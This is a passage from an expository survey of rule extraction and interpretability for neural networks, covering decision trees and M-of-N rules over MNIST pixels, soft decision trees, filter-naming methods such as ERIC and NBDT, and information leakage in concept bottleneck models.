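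Allowing a few errors shortens the description more than slanting the sides does, at least in the comparison that Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) make in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*. They grow many decision trees from random inputs that the network has labelled, take boxes from the trees, and test each box on fresh random inputs. If about 1,380 inputs from a box all get the desired answer, we can be 99.9% confident that at least 99.5% of the box does. On a simulated flight-control task, the program from Zhang and colleagues produced 1,002 shapes that covered 78.7% of the region, while 136 boxes with an error of 0.3% covered 90.1%. Much of a proven description's length therefore seems to come from ruling out rare exceptions.

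Marzari and colleagues did not use images because they wanted regions that a person could interpret and act on, and they argued that image data lack the meaning this requires.

### Is the network its own best description?

Thrun doubted that anyone would ever find a way to turn arbitrary networks into accurate, compact sets of rules. He wrote that "neural networks are their own best description" and that rules might not suit a complex network.

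His own experiment supports him if explanations are judged by length. A fully connected network with five inputs, five hidden units and four outputs has 54 weights and constants. Even if each of the 10,000 rules had only two limits, like the rule about joints 2 and 3, the list would contain 20,000 numbers and still leave out 15.6% of the space. But even when a network is the shortest complete description of itself, it can be a poor explanation. An operator can't tell by reading the 54 numbers which joints she can move safely, whereas she can remember the rule about joints 2 and 3 and use it for about a sixth of all positions.

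The experiment also doesn't rule out a short description in some other language. An engineer would calculate the height of the tip in one line of trigonometry, using the lengths of the arm's segments and the sines of a few angles. Since Thrun's network modelled the arm quite accurately, the same line would describe the network's answers well except close to the boundary, where a small error in height can change the class. A description made of boxes needs thousands of them because boxes cannot express a sine or a sum of angles. Thrun wanted a more powerful language for the rules. People knew the right terms for the arm long before anyone trained a network on it, but there is no comparable formula for telling a 4 from a 9 by the brightness of its pixels.

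## Handwritten digits: trees and rules over pixels

Reading handwritten digits is one of the easiest tasks in image recognition. Researchers usually use MNIST, a collection of 70,000 scanned digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, and keep 10,000 of them for testing. Each digit is near the middle of the image on a blank background, and a fairly small network classifies more than 99% of the test digits correctly. A method that cannot extract readable rules from such a network is unlikely to extract them from one trained on photographs.

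### One pixel at a time

In *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation*, Liu, Wang and Matwin (2018) trained a network that classified 99.25% of the test digits correctly, then used it to train ordinary decision trees, in which each question compares one pixel with a threshold. For each training picture, the tree learned to reproduce the ten scores, one per digit, from which the network picks its answer. The scores carry more information than the answer alone, since a 4 that could almost pass for a 9 gets a high score for both.

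| Most questions allowed per picture | Accuracy of tree taught by the network | Accuracy of best tree grown from the data |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 71.19% | 68.49% |
| 8 | 81.25% | 80.07% |
| 10 | 86.55% | 84.50% |
| no limit | 88.28% | 87.4% |

Liu and colleagues set the limit at ten levels because they thought people would find deeper trees extremely hard to understand. A ten-level tree can already contain 1,023 questions. Removing the limit added less than two percentage points, so adding more questions of this kind does not close the gap.

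These figures are accuracies, but fidelity must be close to them. The network is wrong on 0.75% of the test digits, so the ten-level tree agrees with it on between 86.55 − 0.75 = 85.8% and 86.55 + 0.75 = 87.3% of them. TREPAN achieved higher fidelity on heart disease and votes with about a dozen questions.

A person explaining why a digit is a 4 would talk about strokes, which are awkward to express in pixels. To express "there is a vertical stroke three pixels high somewhere in the picture", a rule about individual pixels has to list every place where the stroke could be. In a 28 × 28 image, the stroke can start in any of 26 rows and lie in any of 28 columns, so the rule needs 26 × 28 = 728 separate conditions, each on three pixels. One of them is "pixels 378, 406 and 434 are all dark", and the others differ only in position.

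Combining strokes makes this worse. A horizontal stroke three pixels wide also has 728 possible places. A plain list of if-then rules for "a vertical stroke and a horizontal stroke" can need a separate rule for each pair of places, up to 728 × 728 = 529,984 rules. Real strokes also lean, curve and vary in thickness. The trees perform as well as they do partly because the digits are centred, so the upright of a 4 tends to fall on the same few columns, much as alignment put the promoters' binding regions at fixed positions.

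### Rules that slide across the picture

Most image networks are convolutional, which means they avoid this repetition by using filters, small grids of weights that are often 3 by 3. The network slides each filter across the whole picture one pixel at a time, calculating the weighted sum of the pixels under it at each position. Because the weights stay the same, the filter responds to the same pattern wherever it occurs. The sums form a new grid of numbers, and the next layer slides its own filters over that grid.

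*Rule Extraction From Binary Neural Networks With Convolutional Rules for Model Validation* (Burkhardt, Brugger and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to rules. A convolutional rule refers to positions within a small sliding window instead of positions in the picture. With a window one pixel wide and three high, the stroke needs one rule with three conditions, "the top, middle and bottom pixels of the window are all dark". The rule's length now depends on the size of the window instead of the size of the picture.

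To extract such rules, Burkhardt and colleagues trained networks whose hidden units take only two values, which avoids the problem of intermediate values such as 0.4 or 0.6. They also converted the pictures to pure black and white, using patterns of dots to imitate grey. For each filter, they collected the windows it had covered and the unit's response to each, then searched for a formula that reproduces the responses. The formula is a list of alternatives, each requiring certain pixels to be on and others off.

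The program starts from a random formula and repeatedly picks an example that the formula gets wrong. If the unit responded but the formula was false, the program removes conditions from one of the alternatives so that it covers more examples. In the opposite case, it adds a condition. It keeps the formula that does best on a set of held-out examples. Burkhardt and colleagues allowed 40 alternatives per formula and saw no improvement with more.

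They tested the method on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Each test was a yes-or-no task, such as telling a 3 from all other digits, with half of the pictures in each group. Rules extracted layer by layer matched the network's answers more often than rules learned from its answers alone, and the advantage was largest on the photographs. This favours using the network's internal layers when extracting rules, although the rules were less accurate than the network on all three datasets.

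The rules are still hard to read. A formula with 40 alternatives is long, and it describes only one filter. The second-layer formulas refer to first-layer filters instead of pixels, so a reader who wants to know which pixels matter has to substitute the first-layer formulas into them. If one alternative in the second layer requires five first-layer filters to respond, and each of those filters has 40 alternatives, the substitution can produce 40⁵ combinations, or about 100 million.

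Burkhardt and colleagues also drew the rules as pictures, with white for pixels that must be on, black for pixels that must be off and grey for the rest. When they allowed only a few alternatives, a picture often highlighted a single pixel, which was hard to interpret. When they allowed many, there were too many pictures to look at, so they added them up. The sums look like blurred prototypes of a digit or a shirt, but they lose the logical content of the rule, which is which pixels have to occur together.

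On MNIST, readable pictures also required a filter as large as the whole image. A filter of that size has only one possible position, so it cannot slide, and its rule is again about fixed pixels. Burkhardt and colleagues concede that on real data the formulas are "large for human visual inspection". They see more promise in having a program check the formulas for unwanted behaviour.

### The case against interpreting hidden units

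Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, argued that researchers should give up on explaining a deep network's decisions through its individual hidden units. Researchers can see which inputs activate a unit in the first hidden layer and how a unit in the last hidden layer affects the answer, but the causes and effects of units in the layers between are hard to describe in terms of anything meaningful.

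Part of the difficulty is that the effect of one unit depends on all the other units in its layer, a problem Craven and Shavlik had already described for a network's inputs. If a unit becomes active only when units A and B in the layer below are both on, we can't say what A does without knowing whether B is on. In a real layer, we would also need to know the states of a hundred or more other units.

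Frosst and Hinton also argue that a deep network can make reliable decisions by combining a very large number of weak statistical regularities it learns from its data. For example, if 1,001 yes-or-no cues are each right 55% of the time, independently of one another, a majority vote among them is right about 99.9% of the time. A vote among 101 of them is right about 84% of the time, and a vote among 11 about 63%. Real cues in a picture overlap, so the figures would differ, but if a network works this way, any rule short enough to read will be a poor copy of it.

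Some of the regularities are accidents of the training examples, and nothing in the network separates them from the genuine ones. An explanation of the network has to include the accidental ones because they also affect its answers.

### A tree of weighted sums

Frosst and Hinton proposed to leave the hidden units alone and use the network as a teacher for a different kind of model, which they call a soft decision tree. Each question in the tree takes all the pixels into account. At question i, the probability of going right is

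pᵢ(x) = σ(x·wᵢ + bᵢ),

where x is the list of 784 pixel values, wᵢ is a list of 784 weights, bᵢ is a constant and σ is again the smooth curve that runs from 0 to 1. The weights form a filter as large as the picture, so one can print them as an image. In practice, Frosst and Hinton multiply the sum by a further constant before applying σ, which pushes the probabilities towards 0 or 1.

Each leaf of the tree holds ten probabilities, one per digit, that are the same for every picture. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along the path to it. If a picture goes right at the top with probability 0.9 and then left with probability 0.8, it reaches that leaf with probability 0.72. The tree's answer comes from the leaf that the picture is most likely to reach. Averaging over all the leaves is slightly more accurate, but then every filter in the tree contributes to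 every answer. Frosst and Hinton chose the single leaf to keep the explanation short.

The soft tree has a fixed size, and training adjusts all its filters together, whereas an ordinary tree-growing program picks one question at a time. Frosst and Hinton added a penalty for filters that send nearly all the pictures down the same branch, because training otherwise tended to get stuck. The penalty weakens further down the tree, where an uneven split may be right.

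The best eight-level tree trained on the true labels classified 94.45% of the 10,000 test digits correctly (555 mistakes), while the neural network classified 99.21% correctly (79 mistakes). Training the tree on a mixture of the true labels and the network's predicted probabilities raised its accuracy to 96.76% (324 mistakes), about halfway between the two.

Liu and colleagues' tree, which has the same number of levels and was also taught by a network, got 81.25%. The soft tree does much better, probably because each of its questions uses a weighted combination of 784 pixels instead of a single pixel, just as rules with slanted sides need fewer pieces than boxes.

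### Is a path of eight filters an explanation?

According to Frosst and Hinton, one can understand why the tree gave a picture a certain label just by looking at the filters along its path. Their example is a tree of four levels. At one of the lowest questions, only 3 and 8 are still likely, and the filter responds to ink in the two places where it would join the ends of a 3 to make an 8. This is a good explanation because a reader can check it against what she knows about digits, and can predict that drawing in the two missing pieces would change the answer.

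However, the accuracies are for trees of eight levels. Such a tree has 255 filters and 256 leaves, and a path through it involves eight filters with 6,272 weights. There are about 26 leaves per digit on average, so many of the lower questions can't be as simple as 3 against 8. Higher up, a filter has to split several digits from several others, so its total must be positive for one group and negative for the other. There is no reason why one recognisable shape should do that. The printed filter is then a pattern of light and dark patches, and a reader can't tell from it what the filter tests.

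Filters at the top of a tree are sometimes readable. Frosst and Hinton also trained a soft tree to predict the outcome of Connect 4, a board game in which players drop pieces into a grid. Its first filter separates games with pieces at the edges of the board from games with pieces in the centre, which they took as a discovery about the game. Each input describes a square of the board, which means something to a player on its own, and "edge" and "centre" are easy to see in the printed weights. The tree was right 80.60% of the time when trained with a neural network's help, and 78.63% of the time when trained without it.

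For the digits, a reader with a computer can at least calculate how a change in the picture would affect its path through the tree. Darkening one pixel by 0.5 changes the total at each question by half of that pixel's weight, and if a total changes sign, the picture takes a different path. These calculations may not hold for the network, since Frosst and Hinton write that the tree works "in a completely different way" from it. They intend people to use the tree instead of the network, so in Zhou's terms they wanted a readable classifier and did not need fidelity.

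*From explanation to intervention*, a 2024 study of networks used in radiology, argues that fidelity could not be meaningfully measured for a soft tree trained to match the network's predictions. But the accuracies again put narrow limits on fidelity for ordinary test digits. The network is wrong on 79 of them, so this soft tree must agree with it on between 95.97% and 97.55%. This is better than any of the single-pixel trees and close to what TREPAN achieved on votes in Congress.

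Fidelity on unusual digits is less certain. The network's filters slide across the image, so it can recognise a stroke in many positions, while the tree's filters are fixed. Moving every digit three pixels to the right would probably make the two agree much less often. The accuracies also don't show how often the tree agrees with the network on the 79 digits the network gets wrong, which a user might most want explained.

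### Rules for one layer at a time

In *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020) tested the claim that rules cannot explain hidden units. They returned to M-of-N rules and measured how short a rule could be in each layer of a network and still predict a unit from the layer below.

Their digit networks have two convolutional layers, followed by a layer of 128 units and an output layer with one unit per digit. Before writing a rule, they turn each unit into a yes-or-no condition by choosing a threshold. They pick the threshold for the unit they want to explain that gives the most information about the network's final answer, and the thresholds for its inputs that give the most information about that unit.

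The error E of a rule is the share of test examples on which it gives a different value from the network, so it is the opposite of fidelity, measured for a single unit. The complexity is the length of the rule after writing it out as a list of alternatives. An M-of-N rule has one alternative for each way of choosing M conditions from N, and each alternative has M conditions, so its length is M·C(N,M), where C(N,M) is the number of ways to choose. For example:

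- a 3-of-4 rule has 4 alternatives of 3 conditions, or 12 conditions in all;
- a 5-of-13 rule has 1,287 alternatives of 5 conditions, or 6,435 in all.

To compare units with different numbers of inputs, they define a rule's complexity C as the logarithm of this length divided by the logarithm of the greatest possible length. For a unit with 25 inputs, the greatest length is about 68 million, so C is 0.49 for the 5-of-13 rule and 0.14 for the 3-of-4 rule. The search looks for the rule with the lowest E + βC. If β is zero, the search considers only the error. A larger β favours shorter rules.

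There are too many subsets of 128 inputs to try them all, so Odense and d'Avila Garcez rank the inputs by the size of their weights and consider only M-of-N rules about the top one, the top two, the top three and so on, with every possible M. This leaves 8,256 candidates. The shortcut finds the best M-of-N rule if the inputs can take all combinations of values, but it may miss that rule if some inputs usually occur together, as neighbouring pixels do.

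By this measure, a 5-of-13 rule is more than 500 times as long as a 3-of-4 rule, which seems too harsh a penalty. Towell and Shavlik adopted the M-of-N form because a person can understand "at least 5 of these 13" without writing out the alternatives.

Both rules come from a first-layer filter in a network trained on pictures of clothes. The 5-of-13 rule had an error of about 2.5%, the 3-of-4 rule 4.3%, and a rule with one condition 13%. (Odense and d'Avila Garcez print these as 0.025%, 0.043% and 0.13%, but comparing their text with their table of final-layer results suggests that such figures are fractions rather than percentages.) The unit they describe was the most informative of the filter's 784, but knowing whether it is active gives less than 1% of the information needed to tell ten kinds of clothing apart. This fits Frosst and Hinton's description of a network that adds up many weak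 regularities.

How well the method worked on the digit networks depended heavily on the layer. In the two networks trained on labelled examples, the layer of 128 units was the hardest to describe. Even the best rules for it had a relatively high error, however long they were. Odense and d'Avila Garcez suspect that many of a unit's inputs each matter too little to be included in a rule but together affect the unit considerably. The first two layers were easier to describe, but Odense and d'Avila Garcez considered only the final layer's rules both accurate and comprehensible enough.

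They repeated the extraction for the final layer on two more networks, one trained on clothes and one on the Olivetti collection of faces.

| Pictures | Complexity with β = 0 | Agreement with the network | Complexity with β = 0.1 | Agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.03 | 100% | 0.024 | 99.9% |
| Digits | 0.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 98.7% |
| Clothes | 0.28 | 99.3% | 0.06 | 98.8% |

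For the digits, the complexity formula implies that a typical rule shrinks from roughly 10²⁷ conditions to a couple of hundred, about the length of a 3-of-9 rule, while agreement with the network falls by 0.9 percentage points. The rules become far shorter once they are allowed a few errors, as with the boxes of Marzari and colleagues. The agreement is slightly less impressive than it looks because each rule covers only one output unit. With ten digits, a rule that always answers "not a 7" agrees with the network about 90% of the time. The test on faces also used the entire collection, which presumably includes the training pictures.

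The larger problem is that the rules refer to hidden units that have no names. A rule for the final layer of the digit network has the form "the answer is 7 if at least 3 of these 9 hidden units are above their thresholds". It is short and nearly always right, but the nine units belong to the 128-unit layer that yielded the worst rules, so there is no good rule to explain why any of them is active. Odense and d'Avila Garcez suggest explaining those few units with other methods, such as measures of which parts of a picture influence them. The rules still help by reducing the number of units that need explaining from 128 to a handful.

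Odense and d'Avila Garcez also tested the final-layer rules on 1,000 digits whose pixels they had altered slightly, in the direction that most increases the network's error, until the network misclassified every one. The most complex rules, put in place of the output layer, classified 376 of them correctly. The researchers present this as a possible gain in robustness, but it makes the rules a worse explanation of the network. The rules agreed with the network on 99.6% of ordinary digits but disagreed on more than a third of the altered ones, so anyone who relied on them to predict how the network would respond to small changes in a picture would often have been wrong.

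### The network or the rule language

The results of Frosst and Hinton, Odense and d'Avila Garcez, and Liu and colleagues together suggest that these methods fail both because of what networks are like and because pixels and if-then rules are poorly suited to explaining them. Frosst and Hinton attribute the difficulty to distributed representations. Odense and d'Avila Garcez leave open whether better extraction methods could overcome the limits they found.

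The language a tree uses clearly affects its accuracy. With eight levels, a tree classifies 81.25% of digits correctly when its questions are about single pixels and 96.76% when they are about weighted sums of pixels. The teacher networks are both right on about 99.2% of digits, so they can hardly account for the difference.

But the same language suits some networks better than others. Odense and d'Avila Garcez trained a third digit network with the same layers, but trained the first three as an autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct pictures without using labels. Only the output layer learned from labels. The layer of 128 units was easier to describe than before, but they could not extract accurate rules of any length for the output layer. Their abstract nevertheless lists autoencoders among the successes. A smaller change, to the type of hidden unit, also had an effect.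 Rules for the first three layers could be much shorter when the units' output levelled off at both ends than when it could grow without limit.

A more thorough search probably wouldn't have found much more accurate rules, at least on small networks. On data about cars and bacteria, Odense and d'Avila Garcez compared their shortcut with CORELS, a program that finds the best possible list of rules within set limits. At similar complexity, the CORELS rules were about one to three percentage points more accurate. On a promoter network with 25 hidden units, CORELS ran out of memory, and the M-of-N rules for the hidden units were right 89% of the time. That network's inputs were DNA letters, so inputs with clear meanings don't guarantee that the hidden units will follow short rules.

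A tree can also be much less accurate than a network when the inputs aren't pixels. Frosst and Hinton tested theirs on printed capital letters, each described by a short list of numerical measurements instead of a picture. A group of networks got 95.9% right, and a nine-level soft tree that learned from them got 81.0%. That gap is six times as wide as the one for the digits.

In *Towards a theory of model distillation*, Boix-Adserà (2024) instead trained networks on tasks that have a short description. He made up small decision trees over 100 yes-or-no inputs, trained a deep network on examples labelled by each tree, and then tried to recover the tree from the network.

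His method tests whether some weighted sum of all the hidden units closely reproduces a combination of conditions, such as "input 12 is on and input 40 is off". If so, the network probably computes that combination on the way to its answer. Because the test uses all the hidden units together, no single unit has to stand for anything. The method starts with single conditions, keeps those reproduced most closely, extends each by one more condition and tests again. Finally, it builds the best tree it can from the combinations it has kept.

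For trees with up to four levels, the most thorough runs recovered trees that were right on every input. With five levels, four of the five recovered trees were right on every input, and the other was right on 97%. The search tested about 540,000 of 2.5 billion combinations. So distributed representation does not by itself prevent anyone from extracting rules, as long as the network has learned something that short rules can express.

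Boix-Adserà warns against expecting arbitrary networks to simplify in this way. His inputs were also random and independent, unlike pixels. For digits, nobody has found a short description in terms of pixels, and one is unlikely to exist, since a single small stroke takes 728 conditions to describe. Thrun suspected that a complex network has no shorter description than itself. Even if he was wrong, a short description in pixels would still be unlikely, because a description that is short in terms of strokes and loops could be very long in pixels.

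Wagner (2022), in *Reasoning About What Has Been Learned*, tried soft trees on images of digits and clothes and on colour photographs. To overcome the limits he found in soft trees and in another method, he turned to logical statements about concepts people already have names for.

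## Scenes and birds: rules over concepts inside the network

Rules about pixels get long because each one has to describe a shape pixel by pixel. The last layers of a trained network combine the pixels into larger patterns, so a rule that refers to those layers can be short. But such a rule explains something only if the reader knows what the patterns are, and the rule for the digit network referred to nine hidden units without saying what they represented. Researchers working on photographs have either looked for names for the patterns in a finished network, or chosen named patterns first and trained the network to use them.

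### Turning filters into symbols

In *ERIC* (2020), Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi extracted rules from networks that recognise road scenes. They used photographs of five kinds of road (desert road, driveway, forest road, highway and street) and trained one network for each of the ten possible sets of three. The networks used a common design called VGG16, whose last convolutional layer has 512 filters.

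A filter responds to a photograph with a grid of numbers, one for each position in the picture. ERIC adds up the absolute values of these numbers and compares the total with the filter's average total over the training photographs. If the average is 40, the filter is "true" for a photograph with a total of 55 and "false" for one with a total of 38. This step discards where the filter responded and most of the information about how strongly it responded.

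Each photograph is now a list of 512 true-or-false values. A decision-tree algorithm similar to C4.5 finds the filters that best predict the network's answer, and every path through the tree becomes a rule with at most six conditions. For the network that classifies pictures as desert roads, forest roads or streets, one rule is "if LW is true and SG is false, the picture is a street", where LW and SG are codes for two filters.

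The rule sets are short for a network of this size. The three below include the two that performed best and worst of the ten on test photographs.

| Kinds of road | Network accuracy | Rule accuracy | Rules | Conditions in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert, forest, street | 94.7% | 90.3% | 25 | 127 |
| Desert, forest, highway | 81.5% | 81.4% | 36 | 196 |
| Driveway, forest, street | 90.9% | 69.6% | 33 | 181 |

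Over all ten, the networks averaged 87.9% accuracy and the rules 78.3%. Townsend and colleagues show fidelity only in graphs, but the accuracies again limit what it can be. For desert roads, forest roads and streets, the rules must agree with the network on between 85.0% and 95.6% of the test photographs. For driveways, forest roads and streets, the range is 60.5% to 78.7%, which is poor. In the middle row of the table, the two accuracies match closely, but fidelity could be as low as 62.9% because the network and the rules could be making their mistakes on different photographs.

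Fidelity generally improved with longer rules and with rules that referred to later layers. Townsend and colleagues also tried to explain the last layer's filters in terms of the previous layer's, continuing back through six layers. Accuracy fell with each added layer, and the number of conditions grew exponentially. ERIC therefore works best as a description of the network's final step, and it does not explain how the thirteen convolutional layers turn pixels into LW and SG.

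### What does a filter stand for?

Townsend and colleagues labelled a filter by looking at the ten training photographs with the highest totals and choosing a word that seemed to fit. The photographs for LW showed crowds, and those for SG showed desert roads with patches of grass. With the labels "crowd" and "grass", the rule becomes "if there is a crowd and no grass, the picture is a street".

No person would recognise a street this way, but the network had been trained on only three kinds of road, and crowds are rare in deserts and forests. The rules also helped explain the network's mistakes. One forest photograph showed people and no grass, and both the network and the rules classified it as a street.

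However, the label "grass" goes beyond the evidence. SG responded mostly to desert roads, so it may detect dry grass on sand, or the general look of such a road, and ignore a green lawn. A reader who takes the label literally will expect a lawn to count against "street", and may be wrong. Measuring fidelity cannot reveal this error, because the rules give the same answers whatever the filters are called. Testing the label would require adding lawns to photographs of streets and checking whether SG becomes true.

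Some filters were hard to name. Townsend and colleagues settled on "grey" for one of them. They called another "TreesMisc" because it responded to forest photographs with something in the middle, sometimes a car, once a lake and once some planks of wood. They suggest that it may have picked up a regularity that people have no word for. Their method also assumes that each filter stands for one thing, although many units in image networks respond to several unrelated things.

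### Automatic names

If all the pictures have the same layout, a filter can be roughly named after the place where it responds. Ngan, Garcez and Townsend (2022), in *Extracting Meaningful High-Fidelity Knowledge from Convolutional Neural Networks*, combined a filter's responses to the ten pictures that activated it most strongly into a "fingerprint", a map of where it usually responds. One of their networks told men from women in front-facing photographs with 93.0% accuracy. Rules with at most three conditions were right 87.3% of the time and matched the network's answer 91.1% of the time. But a fingerprint over the mouth doesn't show whether the filter responds to lipstick, a moustache or a smile.

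Even the place a filter responds to can vary from one picture to the next. *Generating Human-Interpretable Rules from Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) describes a similar network retrained until only two or three of its 512 filters still responded to anything. A small tree built on the position and shape of the responding regions distinguished men from women with 89.6% accuracy. In the example photographs, one of the filters marks a man's chin and mouth but a woman's eyebrow. Although the tree is very small, no single word describes what this filter detects.

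The program NeSyFOLD names filters using photographs in which people have already outlined and labelled the objects. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), it finds the pictures that activate a filter most strongly and compares the outlines with the regions where the filter responds. A filter that responds mainly inside the outlines of beds would get the name "bed". This removes the guesswork, but someone has to draw the outlines, and the program can only find things the annotators thought to label.

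Boutay, Leblanc and colleagues, in *Explaining CNN Classifications Using Small Patches* (2025), point out that most collections of pictures have no such annotations. Instead of named concepts, their rules use small squares of the picture, 7 by 7 pixels for digits, with conditions on how strongly each square suggests a particular class. They obtained large rule sets even for handwritten digits, and they attribute the size of the rule sets for colour photographs to the many positions, angles and scales in which an object such as a cat can appear.

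*Towards a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, by Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, uses the longest list of possible labels, about two million categories derived from Wikipedia. Their program uses formal logic to choose a label from this list for each hidden unit. They stress that a unit labelled "sky" should respond when a picture contains sky, which researchers usually check, but should also stay inactive when the picture contains only a river or a skyscraper. They therefore attach an error margin to each label, which estimates how likely a picture that activates the unit is to contain the named thing.

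An error margin improves on a bare label because it helps the reader judge how far to trust a rule that uses the label. The labels themselves could be better. People who judged them for Dalal and colleagues rated labels written by humans best, followed by those from GPT-4, a language model, and then those from the logic program. But one can check how the logic program arrived at a label, whereas GPT-4 is itself a network that nobody can fully explain.

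### Decision trees on top of a network

ERIC loses accuracy partly because it reduces every filter to true or false. *NBDT* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2021) kept the network's numerical values and replaced only its last layer with a decision tree. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the tree was 76.60% accurate, compared with 77.23% for the original network. Earlier trees had lost far more accuracy on photographs. This one scales because the network still computes the features, and the tree only uses them to classify the image. Each question in the tree is a weighted sum, as in the soft trees for digits, but over the last hidden layer instead of the pixels.

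The program builds the tree from the network's weights for each class. It repeatedly joins the classes or groups with the most similar weights, and gives each branch the average weights of the classes below it. Further training then improves the decisions at the branches. To classify a photograph, the tree multiplies the probabilities along each path, as the soft trees do.

The branches get their names from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns by meaning. A branch that leads to "dog" and "cat" is named "mammal", the most specific category that contains both. But the network groups things by how they look, and Wan and colleagues note that birds look more like planes than like cats, because birds and planes both appear against the sky. WordNet has no noun for "things seen against the sky", so a branch that leads to birds and planes gets a name that doesn't describe what they have in common.

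Wan and colleagues tested the explanations on people, which is rare in this field. Participants saw explanations for three pictures and had to pick the one the model had misclassified. They chose correctly in 237 of 600 responses when shown the tree's decisions (except the last one), and in 87 when shown heatmaps. Guessing would give about 200, so the tree helped only a little and the heatmaps seem to have misled people, although Wan and colleagues describe the tree's result as nearly three times better.

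In another test, the pictures were so blurred that participants had to rely on the models. They sided with the tree in 52% of responses, although it was right for only 30% of the pictures. Wan and colleagues count this as a gain in trust, but participants who followed the tree when it was usually wrong had not understood it.

### Choosing the concepts before training

Naming filters after training can't work if the network has no filter for the concept people want to talk about. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) instead chose the concepts first and trained a network to predict them from a photograph. The concepts form a bottleneck because a second part of the model predicts the answer from them alone, without access to the photograph.

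One of Koh and colleagues' tasks was to identify the species of birds in CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Paid online workers had described each bird by features such as wing colour and beak shape, and Koh and colleagues used 112 of these features as concepts. They resized one layer of an ordinary image network to 112 units and trained each unit to match one concept. A single layer then predicts the species from weighted sums of these units' outputs.

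In independent training, the species part learns from the true concepts, and in sequential training it learns from the concept scores that the first part produces. Joint training adjusts both parts together, so the concept scores can shift in ways that help predict the species.

| Model | Species accuracy | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 76.0% | 96.6% |
| Sequential | 75.7% | 96.6% |
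| Joint | 80.1% | 96.9% |
| Ordinary network | 82.5% | 90.7% |

The ordinary network's concept accuracy measures how well weighted sums of its hidden units predict the concepts. The joint model's species accuracy is only 2.4 percentage points lower than the ordinary network's. On a second task, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy.

The main attraction of such a model is that a person can correct it. Suppose the concept "red breast" has a weight of −4 in the total for "crow", and the model wrongly detects a red breast on a crow. A birdwatcher can change the concept's score from 1 to 0, which raises the total for "crow" by 4 and may change the answer. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing some of the wrong concept scores with the true ones, and accuracy rose well above that of the ordinary network.

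The same arithmetic answers counterfactual questions. To check whether the model would still have predicted "crow" without the black wings, a user can change the score for black wings and read off the result. The answer is exact because the species part is the model itself, not a copy of it. The species part is not especially short, with 22,400 weights, but each weight connects one of 112 named concepts to one of 200 named species.

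These answers hold for changes to the concept scores. Koh and colleagues say corrections are valid only if the scores correspond to the real concepts, and they took the high concept accuracy as a sign that the scores do.

### Scores that say more than their names

High concept accuracy was weak evidence, partly because of how Koh and colleagues prepared the labels. The original descriptions of the birds were noisy, so they decided each concept by majority vote within a species. If more than half of the crow photographs had the label "black wings", they gave every crow photograph that label. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) notes that other researchers then did the same.

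After the vote, a crow whose legs are hidden behind a branch is labelled with the same leg colour as every other crow. A network that recognises the species can therefore predict all 112 concepts correctly without detecting any of them in the image.

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that the voted labels agree with the descriptions of the individual photographs in only about 82% of cases. A network whose outputs matched what is visible in each photograph would therefore reach about 82% concept accuracy, far below the 97% that Koh and colleagues found. Their network presumably makes up the difference by recognising the species, or something close to it, and outputting the usual features of such birds.

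They also trained classifiers to predict the species using only the true descriptions of each photograph. The best got 37.5% right, about half of what concept bottleneck models achieve. Saralajew and colleagues don't treat this as a strict ceiling, since a single worker described each photograph and made mistakes, and a network may detect subtle differences that yes-or-no labels can't record. Still, the gap is large enough to raise the question of where the rest of the bottleneck models' accuracy comes from.

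Much of it comes from leakage, which means that a concept score carries information its name does not describe. Suppose crows and ravens are equally common and both always have black wings. Knowing that a bird has black wings then says nothing about which of the two it is. But if the model gives crows a score of 0.95 for "black wings" and ravens 0.80, the species part can tell them apart perfectly from a score that officially only says "yes, black wings". *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) states the condition as

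I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where I is the amount of information that one quantity gives about another, Ĉ is the predicted score, C is the true concept and Y is the species. In the example, the true concept gives 0 bits of information about the species and the score gives 1 bit.

To find out how the information gets in, Saralajew and colleagues varied the model's design and trained a new classifier on the concept scores each time. The classifier identified 72% of the birds when the network could use the whole photograph for every concept, but 43% when each score could depend only on a small patch. The lower figure is close to the accuracy that the true concepts allow, so most of the extra information came from outside the patch that a score should depend on.

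However, patches did not make the names accurate. With the voted labels, the model used the head to predict concepts about the body, wings and tail. This shortcut works because the head identifies the species and the species determines the labels.

Covering parts of the bird gives similar results. Saralajew and colleagues report that, in the two kinds of model Raman and colleagues tested, concept accuracy changed by at most 3.5 percentage points whether they hid the part a concept refers to or an irrelevant part. One of these, the concept embedding model, gives each concept a score and a list of numbers, and predicts the species from the list. Saralajew and colleagues found that they could not reconstruct its species predictions from the scores, so a user who reads only the scores is missing part of the reason for the prediction.

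Leakage also undermines corrections. If the score for "curved beak" tracks the look of the whole bird, the species part learns to use it as evidence about the species beyond what the beak shows. A birdwatcher who changes the score after looking at the beak therefore changes that other evidence too, without meaning to. The correction may still help on average, as in the simulations, but its effect no longer follows from what she saw.

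### Replies and remedies

Rounding every score to yes or no removes the difference between 0.95 and 0.80, but it helps less on the bird data than one might expect. Each species has a unique pattern across the 112 voted labels, so a network can recognise the species first and then output its pattern of yeses and noes.

Some researchers dispute that leakage is a fault. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that if the list of concepts is incomplete, a model may need some leakage to be accurate and respond well to corrections, as long as the extra information stays in the right place. Saralajew and colleagues agree that the bird concepts are incomplete and don't count every gain in accuracy as a defect. But this defence gives up part of the original promise, because a model that needs unnamed information to tell two species apart cannot fully explain its choice in named concepts.

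Leakage scores can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs by how much more their predicted concepts reveal about the answer than the true concepts do. Koh's design scored 0.052, the concept embedding model 0.098, and an energy-based design 0.002. The energy-based design leaks so little because it predicts the answer from the image instead of the concepts, which means its concept scores don't explain the answer.

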